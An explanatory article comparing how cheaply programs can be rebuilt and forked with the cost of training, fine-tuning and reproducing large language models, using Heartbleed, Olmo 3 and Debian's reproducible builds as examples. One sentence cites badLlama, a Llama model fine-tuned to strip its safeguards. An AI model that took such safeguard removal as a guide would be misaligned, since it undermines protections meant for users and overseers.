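# Cost and reproducibility barriers to modifying AI models compared with software

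## How software is built and how a model is trained

Computer programs and artificial intelligence (AI) models both reach users as files, but they are made differently. Programmers write a program as source code, text in a programming language, and a build (or compilation) automatically translates it into something a machine can run. A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. A training process, not a programmer, calculates these weights from an enormous body of text. A programmer can change a program by editing the source code and building it again, often within minutes. Changing a model as thoroughly requires training it again, which costs far more.

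The open-source movement developed around programs. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms for a program's users: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. The GNU Project, a long-running effort to build a free operating system, justifies these freedoms partly on the grounds that software is much easier to copy and change than chairs or sandwiches. It also requires that the freedom to change a program be practical, so if a device won't run a user's altered version, it counts the program as unfree, whatever its licence.

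Building a program from its source code is cheap, so almost anyone who has the code can check it, change it, or fork it (start an independent version from a copy). Some argue that the high cost of training weakens all of these freedoms for large AI models, even when the developer publishes everything. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Position*. They write that open-source software assumes a competent person with an ordinary computer can use, modify and redistribute a project, and that this assumption fails for large models.

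### One edit to a program

In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a code library that encrypts internet traffic, had to fix a serious bug that soon became known as Heartbleed. The library's heartbeat feature lets a computer test whether a connection is still working by sending a short message and stating its length. The computer at the other end then sends the same message back. The faulty code copied back as many bytes as the sender had stated, without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send a short message, state a longer length, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in the other computer's memory (OpenSSL, 2014).

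The repair, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), changed two source files late on 5 April, adding 27 lines and removing 13. The new code adds up the expected size of a heartbeat message (one byte for its type, two for its length, the announced contents, and sixteen bytes of padding) and silently drops the message if the total is larger than the record received. Anyone who reads the programming language C can see what the edit does and judge whether it is right.

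Edited source code has no effect until somebody builds it. OpenSSL's *Build and Install* gives three commands for Linux and macOS, which configure the build for the machine, run it, and test the result. The second command runs a tool named make. According to the GNU Project's manual, *GNU make*, the tool determines which pieces of a large program need recompiling and recompiles them. A developer who had already built OpenSSL would therefore have recompiled the two altered files and little else.

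On 7 April OpenSSL told its users to upgrade to the corrected release, 1.0.1g. Users who could not upgrade immediately could instead rebuild their existing version with an option that leaves out the heartbeat feature. They needed the source code and a compiler, but no further help from OpenSSL.

An edit made to one copy of a program can often be reused in others. GitHub's *About forks* explains that the owner of a fork can experiment without affecting the original project and can offer changes back through a pull request, a proposal that the original's maintainers can inspect and merge. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of Intel and AMD, which regularly contribute code for their own chips to Linux. Other forks stay separate permanently. LibreSSL split from OpenSSL in 2014 and was still releasing new versions in May 2026. Google maintains another OpenSSL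 fork, BoringSSL, for Chrome and Android. Langley, who had helped prepare the Heartbleed repair for OpenSSL in April 2014, added it to BoringSSL that June in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Langley, 2014). The two code bases had diverged by then, and in one of the two files the repaired lines were near line 2,590 in OpenSSL and near line 4,180 in BoringSSL, but the same edit fitted both.

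Forking takes work even with software. According to Google's *BoringSSL*, the project began because keeping Google's own patches in step with each OpenSSL release, in several places at once, took more and more effort. This work takes programmers' time but little computing.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in connected layers. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) puts the count at billions or even trillions of weights for large models. The same network might produce fluent answers or gibberish, depending on its weights.

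Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* for a group of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe the work as a series of stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, then clean it, strip out duplicates and filter out material they do not want. Next comes pretraining, the long stage in which the model learns from all of that text. In the usual method the weights start as random numbers. The model receives a passage and predicts what comes next, and the training program measures how wrong the prediction was. It then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

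new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L, the loss, is the size of the error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error would grow if that one weight *w* rose slightly, and η is a small number that controls the size of the step. The program repeats this with passage after passage until the developers stop it. (Real training uses refinements of the rule, but they keep its shape.)

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce answers and reward the good ones, as judged by people or, in mathematics and programming, by automatic checks of correctness. Finally, they put the model inside a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT,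 a system that adds a chat window, web access, content filters and other models.

A model's recipe is everything a person would need to repeat its training: the data, the training code, the settings and the order of steps. Because people write the recipe, or at least choose it, it is the closest thing a model has to source code, though there is disagreement about which parts count as source code. The weights correspond roughly to the compiled program. Tan and colleagues write that source code used to mean the complete blueprint, while open weights are only the finished product.

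Unlike compiling, training does not turn each piece of input into a separate part of the result that a developer can edit. When Henson added a length check, the compiler turned those lines into a few machine instructions in a definite place. Each finished weight is a random starting value plus a very long run of small corrections, and each correction depended on all the other weights at that moment. If a developer wanted to remove the influence of one training document, subtracting the corrections it caused would not work, because every later correction would have been different without it.

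Reading the weights helps only a little, because nobody wrote them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us". Researchers have explained how models represent some concepts and carry out some simple tasks, and are getting better at doing so.

### Three depths of change

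People can change a model's behavior at three depths. They can change the instructions or tools around the model (depth 1), adjust its existing weights by further training (depth 2), or change the recipe and train again (depth 3).

Depth 1 is ordinary editing of text, which anyone who controls the text can do and undo. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how, from late 2025, the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, more often with each version. The habit was obvious when staff tested GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. OpenAI dealt with it by adding an instruction to the standing text that Codex supplies to the model, leaving the weights unchanged. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also banned talk of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. For users who liked the creatures, OpenAI published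 a short command that starts Codex with those lines deleted.

Depth 2, or fine-tuning, starts from finished weights and trains them further on a small amount of new data, adjusting them in the same way as before. Nobel and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. They also cite a real example, badLlama, a version of Meta's Llama model that somebody altered to remove its safeguards. Developers fine-tune their own products too, because it lets them update a model without repeating pretraining. They cannot use it to change the model's architecture, the plan for how its parts connect, or to start over with different data.

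OpenAI eventually went to depth 3 to deal with the goblins. Its researchers found the cause by counting words in the model's output, because they could not read it from the weights. ChatGPT had a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training for that personality, a reward meant to encourage playful language had scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than answers that didn't. The habit then spread to the model's general behaviour, partly because some of its own outputs became training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, which is why it needed the instruction in Codex.

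The work involved in a depth 3 change depends on how early in the recipe it falls. Rewards and fine-tuning examples belong to post-training, so a developer who kept a copy of the base model could in principle restart from there. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as a protection against misuse, comes at the very beginning, so every later stage has to run again. The tool make can skip files that do not depend on an edit, but every training stage after a change depends on it, because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

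Depth 3 matters especially to outsiders. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make critical safety decisions while choosing data and pretraining, so many of those decisions are fixed before anyone else sees the weights.

### What a release hands over

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of how much developers release, from models that no one outside the developer can use to models with every component public. Three levels on this scale matter most here.

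| Release | What the recipient gets | Depth 1: instructions and tools | Depth 2: further training | Depth 3: new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an app or a programming interface | Yes, on top of the provider's own | Only if the provider offers it | No |
| Open-weight | The weights, to download and run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those who can afford the training |

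The provider of a closed model decides whether and how customers can modify it. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers fine-tune some of its models, but Nobel and colleagues note that the company restricts what they may train on, keeps their data on its own servers and does not give them the weights.

Recipients of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, can run and fine-tune it on their own machines. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this to proprietary desktop software, which users can install and run without seeing its source. The comparison is accurate for depth 3 but somewhat understates what recipients can do at depth 2, since few owners of a compiled program can modify it as readily as the owner of a model's weights can.

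Nobel and colleagues hold that nobody can truly fork a model from its weights alone. They compare it to taking a cake apart to work out its ingredients and how it was baked. Apple could build its Darwin operating system on existing open-source projects because it had their source code, but an engineer outside Meta with only the weights of Llama 2 could not have used them to build Llama 3. Nobel and colleagues also doubt that pull requests can work, because a contributor who cannot study the training data cannot predict what a proposed change would do. Their claim about forking may be slightly overstated, since further training can make a copy of a model somewhat different from the original. But whoever holds the copy still depends on the original developer for anything that requires a new architecture or different pretraining data.

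In principle, fully open releases remove that dependence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release of a Swiss family of models, including the final models, weights saved at major points in training, the datasets and the training code, which includes a fork of an existing training library. The developers use permissive licences throughout, though people who download the final models must first accept an acceptable use policy. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model trained on AMD processors, and its developers also release weights saved at every major stage of training. Outsiders can use these saved weights to change a late stage of training without repeating the early ones.

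However, permission and information do not make a training run affordable. *Puro-2B* (2026), an attempt to train a small model on a tight budget, observes that outsiders may have everything they need to reproduce a run and still find it too expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on 16 models whose weights anyone can download and on 48 training runs of another design for which the researchers could publish recipes and test results but not weights. Anyone who wants one of those 48 models has to train it. Programmers also often release source code without a compiled program, but the recipient can build it with a single command, such as `make`.

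## What a software build and a training run cost

### Building Linux

How much a `make` command costs depends on the program and the machine. Linux, the operating-system kernel inside Android phones and most web servers, is a good test case because it is one of the largest open-source programs and its developers like to time it. In October 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable releases and posts online as gregkh, measured the computers in his office with kcbench, a tool that compiles the kernel and reports how long it took. Other developers replied with times for their own machines, including these:

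| Machine | Time to build Linux 6.17 |
|---|---|
| Dell server with 128-core AMD processors | 22 seconds |
| Apple laptop with an M2 Max chip | 90 seconds |
| Mini PC that cost about $320 | 2 minutes 41 seconds |
| Single-board computer that cost about $150 | about 13 minutes |

The tool compiles everything from scratch, so these times are much longer than the partial rebuild that follows a small edit, but it uses the kernel's default configuration, which includes far fewer drivers than the kernels that Linux distributions ship. The compiler also made a difference. The Dell server needed 29 seconds with Clang, an alternative to the more common GCC. One developer's 2012 laptop took an hour.

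Nobody in the thread gave a price for the Dell server. Assuming it rents for $10 an hour, a 22-second build costs about 6 cents.

Some programs take much longer to build. Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, can take hours on an ordinary desktop computer. Under the pessimistic assumption that it took ten hours on the same server, the build would cost $100.

A fair comparison should also include testing, because a successful build shows only that the code compiles. Large projects run their tests on many kinds of machine, and testing costs vary too much between projects for one figure to represent them all. But if testing a kernel took a thousand times as much machine time as compiling it, the tests would occupy the server for a little over six hours and cost $62.

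### Training Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has described its training in more detail than most developers. Its Olmo 3 models are fully open and have either 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the larger reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B. The institute used a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI work. Developers usually price training by the GPU-hour, or one hour's use of one GPU. The run took 56 × 24 × 1,024, or about 1.38 million, GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $2.75 million.

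Pretraining, on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took about 44 and a half of the 56 days. Midtraining, on a smaller set of carefully chosen text, then took a day and a half, and training the model to handle long documents took about a day. Post-training took the last nine days.

These times include work that went wrong. When everything ran properly, each GPU processed 1,960 tokens per second, so 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining took about 977,000, so crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble used about a fifth of the time. The institute also ran some post-training stages several times. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates (the step size η in the training rule) at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating and merging the results. Reinforcement learning took about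 five days, including at least one lost to instability.

The $2.75 million excludes the cost of Olmo 3.1 Think, which the institute made after the first release by continuing its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That adds about $226,000 at the same price. The figure also excludes research on the recipe, which the institute developed on models with 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the larger one.

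Olmo 3's 56 days are 216,000 times as long as the 22-second kernel build and about 54,000 times as long as the laptop build. Its $2.75 million cost is about 44 million times the 6 cents that the kernel build costs at the assumed server price of $10 an hour. At $20 an hour, the ratio would be 22 million.

The gap is still large under assumptions that favour the model. Training takes 134 times as long as the hypothetical ten-hour, $100 build and costs 27,500 times as much. Even if the whole $320 price of the mini PC is counted towards a single kernel build, training costs about 8,600 times as much. The time ratio varies more than the cost ratio because it depends on how many machines work at once. Pretraining started on 512 GPUs, and if the institute had never moved to 1,024, the run would have taken far longer for about the same money.

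Olmo 3 32B is also a fairly modest model, while Linux is among the largest programs anyone builds. Comparing Linux with a very large model would give a much higher ratio.

### Estimating the cost of other runs

Most developers publish much less, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, usually begins with the amount of arithmetic in a training run. It counts this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars with this formula:

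cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU's peak speed is the largest number of operations it can perform in a second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because GPUs spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, one H800 does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. A training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 4.5 million GPU-hours, which cost about $9 million at $2 each.

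The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The same run costs $4.8 million under the most favourable combination and about $22 million under the least favourable. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because the model spends most of that stage writing answers, which uses GPUs less efficiently. Denain and Wu's main text puts utilisation there at 5% to 20%, but their appendix puts it at 1% to 10%. To account for these uncertainties, they run a simulation with 50,000 random draws from the plausible values and report a range.

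Olmo 3 allows a rough check on the utilisation figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so pretraining a 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 977,000 GPU-hours, which implies an average of 30% of peak speed, inside Epoch's range. The institute measured 41% while the run was going smoothly, but using that figure in the formula would underestimate the cost by about a quarter.

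Another reason Ettinger and colleagues are wary of single dollar figures is that pretraining hours alone leave out post-training and the repeated evaluations between stages. They cite the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, a figure based on market rates for GPU-hours, but report elapsed time for their own model instead.

### How fast the largest runs have become more expensive

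The best-known study of the trend, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It covers 41 frontier models from October 2015 to the end of 2023. A frontier model is generally one of the most capable at a given time, but the study defined it as one of the ten that had used the most computation when it came out. The cost of training these models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million.

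These figures charge each run for the value its hardware lost while the run was going on. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and the study assumes that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Its formula for one chip is:

hourly cost = value at the start of training × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A chip worth $30,000, counting its share of the server and network, would therefore cost about $1.10 an hour before electricity. Renting the same hardware from a cloud company costs more. When Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with rental prices, the estimates were about twice as high on average, but the growth rate was almost the same, at 2.5 times a year. GPT-4's $40 million would therefore be considerably higher at the kind of rental price used to calculate Olmo 3's $2.75 million.

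Cottier and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that training costs are growing faster, at 3.5 times a year, while the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Together, these rates imply that the price of a single operation falls by about 30% a year, but developers still spend more because they use so much more computation.

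The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, roughly 180 times as much as Olmo 3 32B. At 6 cents a build, the same money would pay for about eight billion builds of Linux. Epoch extrapolated the estimate from what xAI disclosed about an earlier model, Grok 3. Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mean its GPUs averaged 57% of the peak speed in the formula. That is much higher than the utilisation Denain and Wu assume, so one of the estimates may be wrong, or xAI may have used faster, less precise arithmetic.

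The record cost of a training run has risen more slowly than either growth rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch's database and shows that its cost grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling every year. At 2.4 times a year, the record would have reached about $740 million by then rather than about $400 million. Training costs may really have grown more slowly, but the chart can't settle this because it covers only models whose costs Epoch has estimated. It would omit a billion-dollar run if the company published nothing about it.

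### Experiments before the final run

The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 cover the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers use a great deal of development compute, which is computing for experiments, failed runs and generating training data. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure the method is right before committing to a large run. Grok 4 may be an example of what can happen otherwise. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model at the time, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspect that it lacked the improved methods other companies were using.

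*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours that the Allen Institute, a nonprofit, used for the whole Olmo 3 family, including both sizes and both the reasoning and ordinary versions. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $3 million for the final runs and $13.7 million for development.

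The institute also used 4.87 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because Frontier uses older AMD chips, whose hours aren't comparable with those of an H100. They also count each chip as two GPUs. Adding the three numbers would therefore overstate the total computation, but omitting the data generation would understate it.

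In the group's earlier work, on models trained mainly through pretraining, development took a smaller share, about 50%. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of training stages, because the institute has to test settings and data for each new one. Experiments made up 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, where the final runs are enormous. They made up 97.5% in midtraining and 97.1% in preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Even in reinforcement learning, where a single run takes many GPU-hours, the share was above 90%.

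Companies seem to follow a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, allowing a one-quarter delay between spending and release. They also used an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

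| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are more certain than the shares. Much of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Epoch AI could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but Denain and Wu consider that too low because they couldn't also remove Hailuo's research spending from the total. The OpenAI share is also very uncertain. For OpenAI's largest run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to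 $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

The shares also measure spending, not the number of operations. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, while researchers debug, wait or restart failed jobs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

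Still, these accounts come from four organisations of very different sizes, and in all of them the final run is the smaller part of the total. They also suggest that Cottier and colleagues underestimated development in their 2024 study, which assumed that a model's total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. The multiple is 5.6 for the Olmo 3 family, and in spending it is about 4.4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI.

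Anthropic's IPO filing, published in October 2026, gives a much larger total but not the share spent on final training runs. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware subtracts another $640 million, its highest estimate for free use of Claude, and concludes that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic says it runs its computing as a single shared resource, and it doesn't disclose the split between those purposes.

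The total is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, estimates that $4.1 billion of that went on training models. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of research computing as the other three companies' did, they would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is only a guess, because the $5.93 billion includes internal use of Claude, such as staff using it to write code.

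### Staff, hardware and data

Most of these accounts cover only computing, but Cottier and colleagues also counted staff in their detailed study of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which Meta built as a counterpart to GPT-3. They found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost if company shares were included in pay, and 19% to 33% if not. Electricity made up only 2% to 6%, and hardware accounted for most of the rest.

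The staff figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues assumed that most of the listed contributors to each model had spent between 5% and 80% of their time on it, and used a median annual cost of $330,000 per person. The same approach suggests that staff could easily have cost more than Olmo 3's final run. If each of the 30 core contributors named by Ettinger and colleagues had spent half a year on the project, their time would have cost about $5 million at that rate. The half-year is a guess, and a nonprofit probably pays less than the companies in the study.

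A price per GPU-hour doesn't show how much money it takes to buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the machines used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million they charged to the run. A company that buys its own machines to compete at that level has to find the larger sum before training starts, though it can use the machines again afterwards. By June 2025 the hardware in xAI's Colossus supercomputer was worth more than $7 billion, according to Epoch AI. Renting avoids this up-front expense for a run of Olmo 3's size. Owning hardware also affects comparisons between companies. Z.ai owns some of its equipment, but its disclosed total covers only what it paid outside suppliers for computing, so its real research costs were higher and the share for final runs was probably somewhat lower than 12.3%.

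The accounts differ in how they count failed work. Ettinger and colleagues include crashes during the training run, but not earlier experiments. Morrison and colleagues count failed runs as development. Denain and Wu include failures in their totals for research spending, but their figures for final runs cover only released models, so a large model that a company trained and then abandoned counts as development. None of the accounts gives a cost for buying text or paying people to write and grade examples.

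### What a fork saves

These costs divide into finding a recipe, which takes experiments and researchers' time, and running it, which takes GPUs for the length of the final run. Software costs divide similarly between writing a program and building it, and there too the first part costs far more. At Cottier and colleagues' $330,000 a year, an hour of a developer's time costs about $160, enough to pay for more than 2,500 builds of Linux at 6 cents each. That figure is for well-paid programmers, but an hour at $50 would still pay for about 800 builds.

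Someone who forks a program gets the existing code for free and can build it for almost nothing. They still have to write their own changes and keep up with updates to the original, as Google found with its patches to OpenSSL.

Someone who forks a fully open model, like someone who forks a program, gets the more expensive part for free. A group that wanted to change Olmo 3's pretraining data and retrain the 32-billion-weight model could use the institute's recipe without repeating the $13.7 million of development or the data generation on Frontier. But the group would still have to pay about $2.75 million for the training run, compared with 6 cents for the software build. Because the original developers have already paid for most of the work in both cases, the difference between forking a program and forking a model comes mostly from the cost of the build or training run.

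The price of a fork falls if its maker can start partway through, from the weights that the Allen Institute saved and released at every stage. Ettinger and colleagues' times for each stage give rough prices:

| First stage that changes | Time to repeat it and everything after it | Cost at $2 a GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 56 days | $2.75 million |
| Midtraining | 11.5 days | $565,000 |
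| Training on long documents | 10 days | $490,000 |
| Post-training | 9 days | $440,000 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5 days | $250,000 |

These prices cover all 1,024 GPUs throughout, although some stages used fewer. They also include the institute's repeated attempts, so a group that got everything right the first time would pay less. Morrison and colleagues count 96,561 GPU-hours for the final preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, which is about $193,000. The version that answers without long reasoning needed only 7,128 GPU-hours, or about $14,000, after the stages the two share. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, because the reasoning model had to write a great many practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

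A group that changes an early stage of training, though, is unlikely to get everything right first time. The institute ran its post-training stages several times because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, there isn't enough theory to predict the best settings for a given base model. Changing the pretraining data would produce a new base model, and the published settings might no longer suit it. The recipe would save the group most of the search for new settings, but probably not all of it. By contrast, a programmer who edits one file rarely has to look for new compiler settings.

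People who receive an open-weight model avoid the cost of finding and running a training recipe, as long as fine-tuning, which is much cheaper, can make the change they want. If the change requires altering pretraining, they must pay for a new run and for working out whatever the developer kept secret.

Some of that knowledge spreads without any release. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a company that learns what worked for the leaders could match their results for a fraction of the original cost. It can learn from publications, rumours, the behaviour of the leaders' models, or distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to focus the effort. This suggests that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits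 the prediction, spending 22.6% on final runs against OpenAI's 9.6%, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai, at 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

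## Whether the same recipe yields the same model

A group that pays for a training run using a published recipe may not get the published model. Programmers who rebuild someone else's program face the same problem and have a strict way to check the result.

### The test for programs

Most people who use free software download it already compiled. Anyone can read the source code, but Levsen (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, points out in *reproduce.debian.net* that nobody, including the people who compiled the file, really knows whether it matches the source code. An attacker who broke into the machine that compiles the software could add something harmful without changing the source code.

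A build is bitwise reproducible if anyone with the same source code, instructions and build environment can produce a bit-for-bit identical file. People who don't trust each other can then build the program separately and compare results. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes this practice, says the aim is to let third parties agree on whether somebody tampered with a build. A match proves only that the program came from the source code. As Levsen says, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure, so somebody also has to read the source code.

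In May 2026 Debian began to enforce the standard. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The software that moves packages into testing, the collection that becomes the next release (code-named forky), now blocks new packages that Debian can't reproduce and existing ones that are no longer reproducible. Existing packages that never met the standard can stay for now. In a follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers accepted that there would be exceptions and asked developers who need one to explain why they can't fix the problem.

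Reproducible Builds runs a stress test that rebuilds Debian packages under deliberately varied conditions. In a June 2026 snapshot for standard 64-bit PC processors, 36,485 packages, or 95.4% of Debian's forky release, built reproducibly, while 3.3% gave different results and 0.9% didn't build at all. Levsen reports on a gentler test, which uses Debian's records of the original build to repeat it as closely as possible. In May, this test reproduced 97.2% of forky's packages for the same processors. Gevers writes that some people call it easy, but that it is the test that matters to users because it checks the files they install. Levsen lists timestamps as the main cause of failure, followed by build paths. If a tool writes the date or a folder name into its output, the file changes whenever the date or folder does.

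Other kinds of software are further behind. Reproducible Builds summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases of Python packages, in which one automatic tool matched the published file byte for byte in 15.4% of its rebuilds and another in 19.1%. When the researchers used a program that ignores harmless differences, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source code matched. Reproducibility can also decline over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible when it published them. Researchers who later tried to rebuild them succeeded with only 83%, mainly because other code the apps needed was no longer available. Of the versions that did build, 94% still matched.

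### Why training runs diverge

Developers can repeat the random choices in training by fixing the seed, the number the computer generates them from. Two runs with the same seed can still diverge, mostly because of rounding.

Computers usually store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. A machine that keeps three significant digits can therefore get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, so the same problem appears at a later digit. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 gives 16,777,216 in one order and 16,777,218 in the other.

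Training consists largely of sums like these, with thousands of terms each. A GPU splits a sum among many small processing units, which add up their shares in parallel, and then combines the partial totals. The split depends on the model of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how much text each GPU handles at a time. In some operations the units add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of addition can change between two runs on the same machine.

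Software also adds variation. A GPU library contains many routines for multiplying matrices, which add numbers in different orders, and it often searches for the fastest by timing them. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on three generations of Nvidia GPU. It chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the chosen settings changed for one of the nine shapes.

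Machines can also differ in how they round a × b + c. Some hardware instructions multiply, round, add, and round again, while a fused instruction rounds only once, at the end. With three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if the machine rounds the product first and to 0.0001 if it doesn't. This example exaggerates the effect, since the two methods usually disagree only in the last digit. Compilers choose between these methods differently on different hardware. Apple's GPUs also treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them.

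Nvidia's GPUs do most of their matrix arithmetic in specialised circuits called tensor cores. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce Nvidia's arithmetic exactly, explains that programmers can only partly see how these circuits round. Cooper and colleagues report that the rounding also differs between generations. So even two machines that add numbers in the same order can get different results.

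The same seed gives different random sequences on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU because each uses its own random-number generator. Most training software also divides documents according to the number of GPUs, so a run on 64 GPUs will usually group the documents differently from a run on 48.

The individual discrepancies are tiny. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with Nvidia's own library on the three GPUs, and none gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. One Llama model puts the current date into its prompt, so tests that ran past midnight made the GPUs look much less consistent than they were, until the researchers held the date constant.

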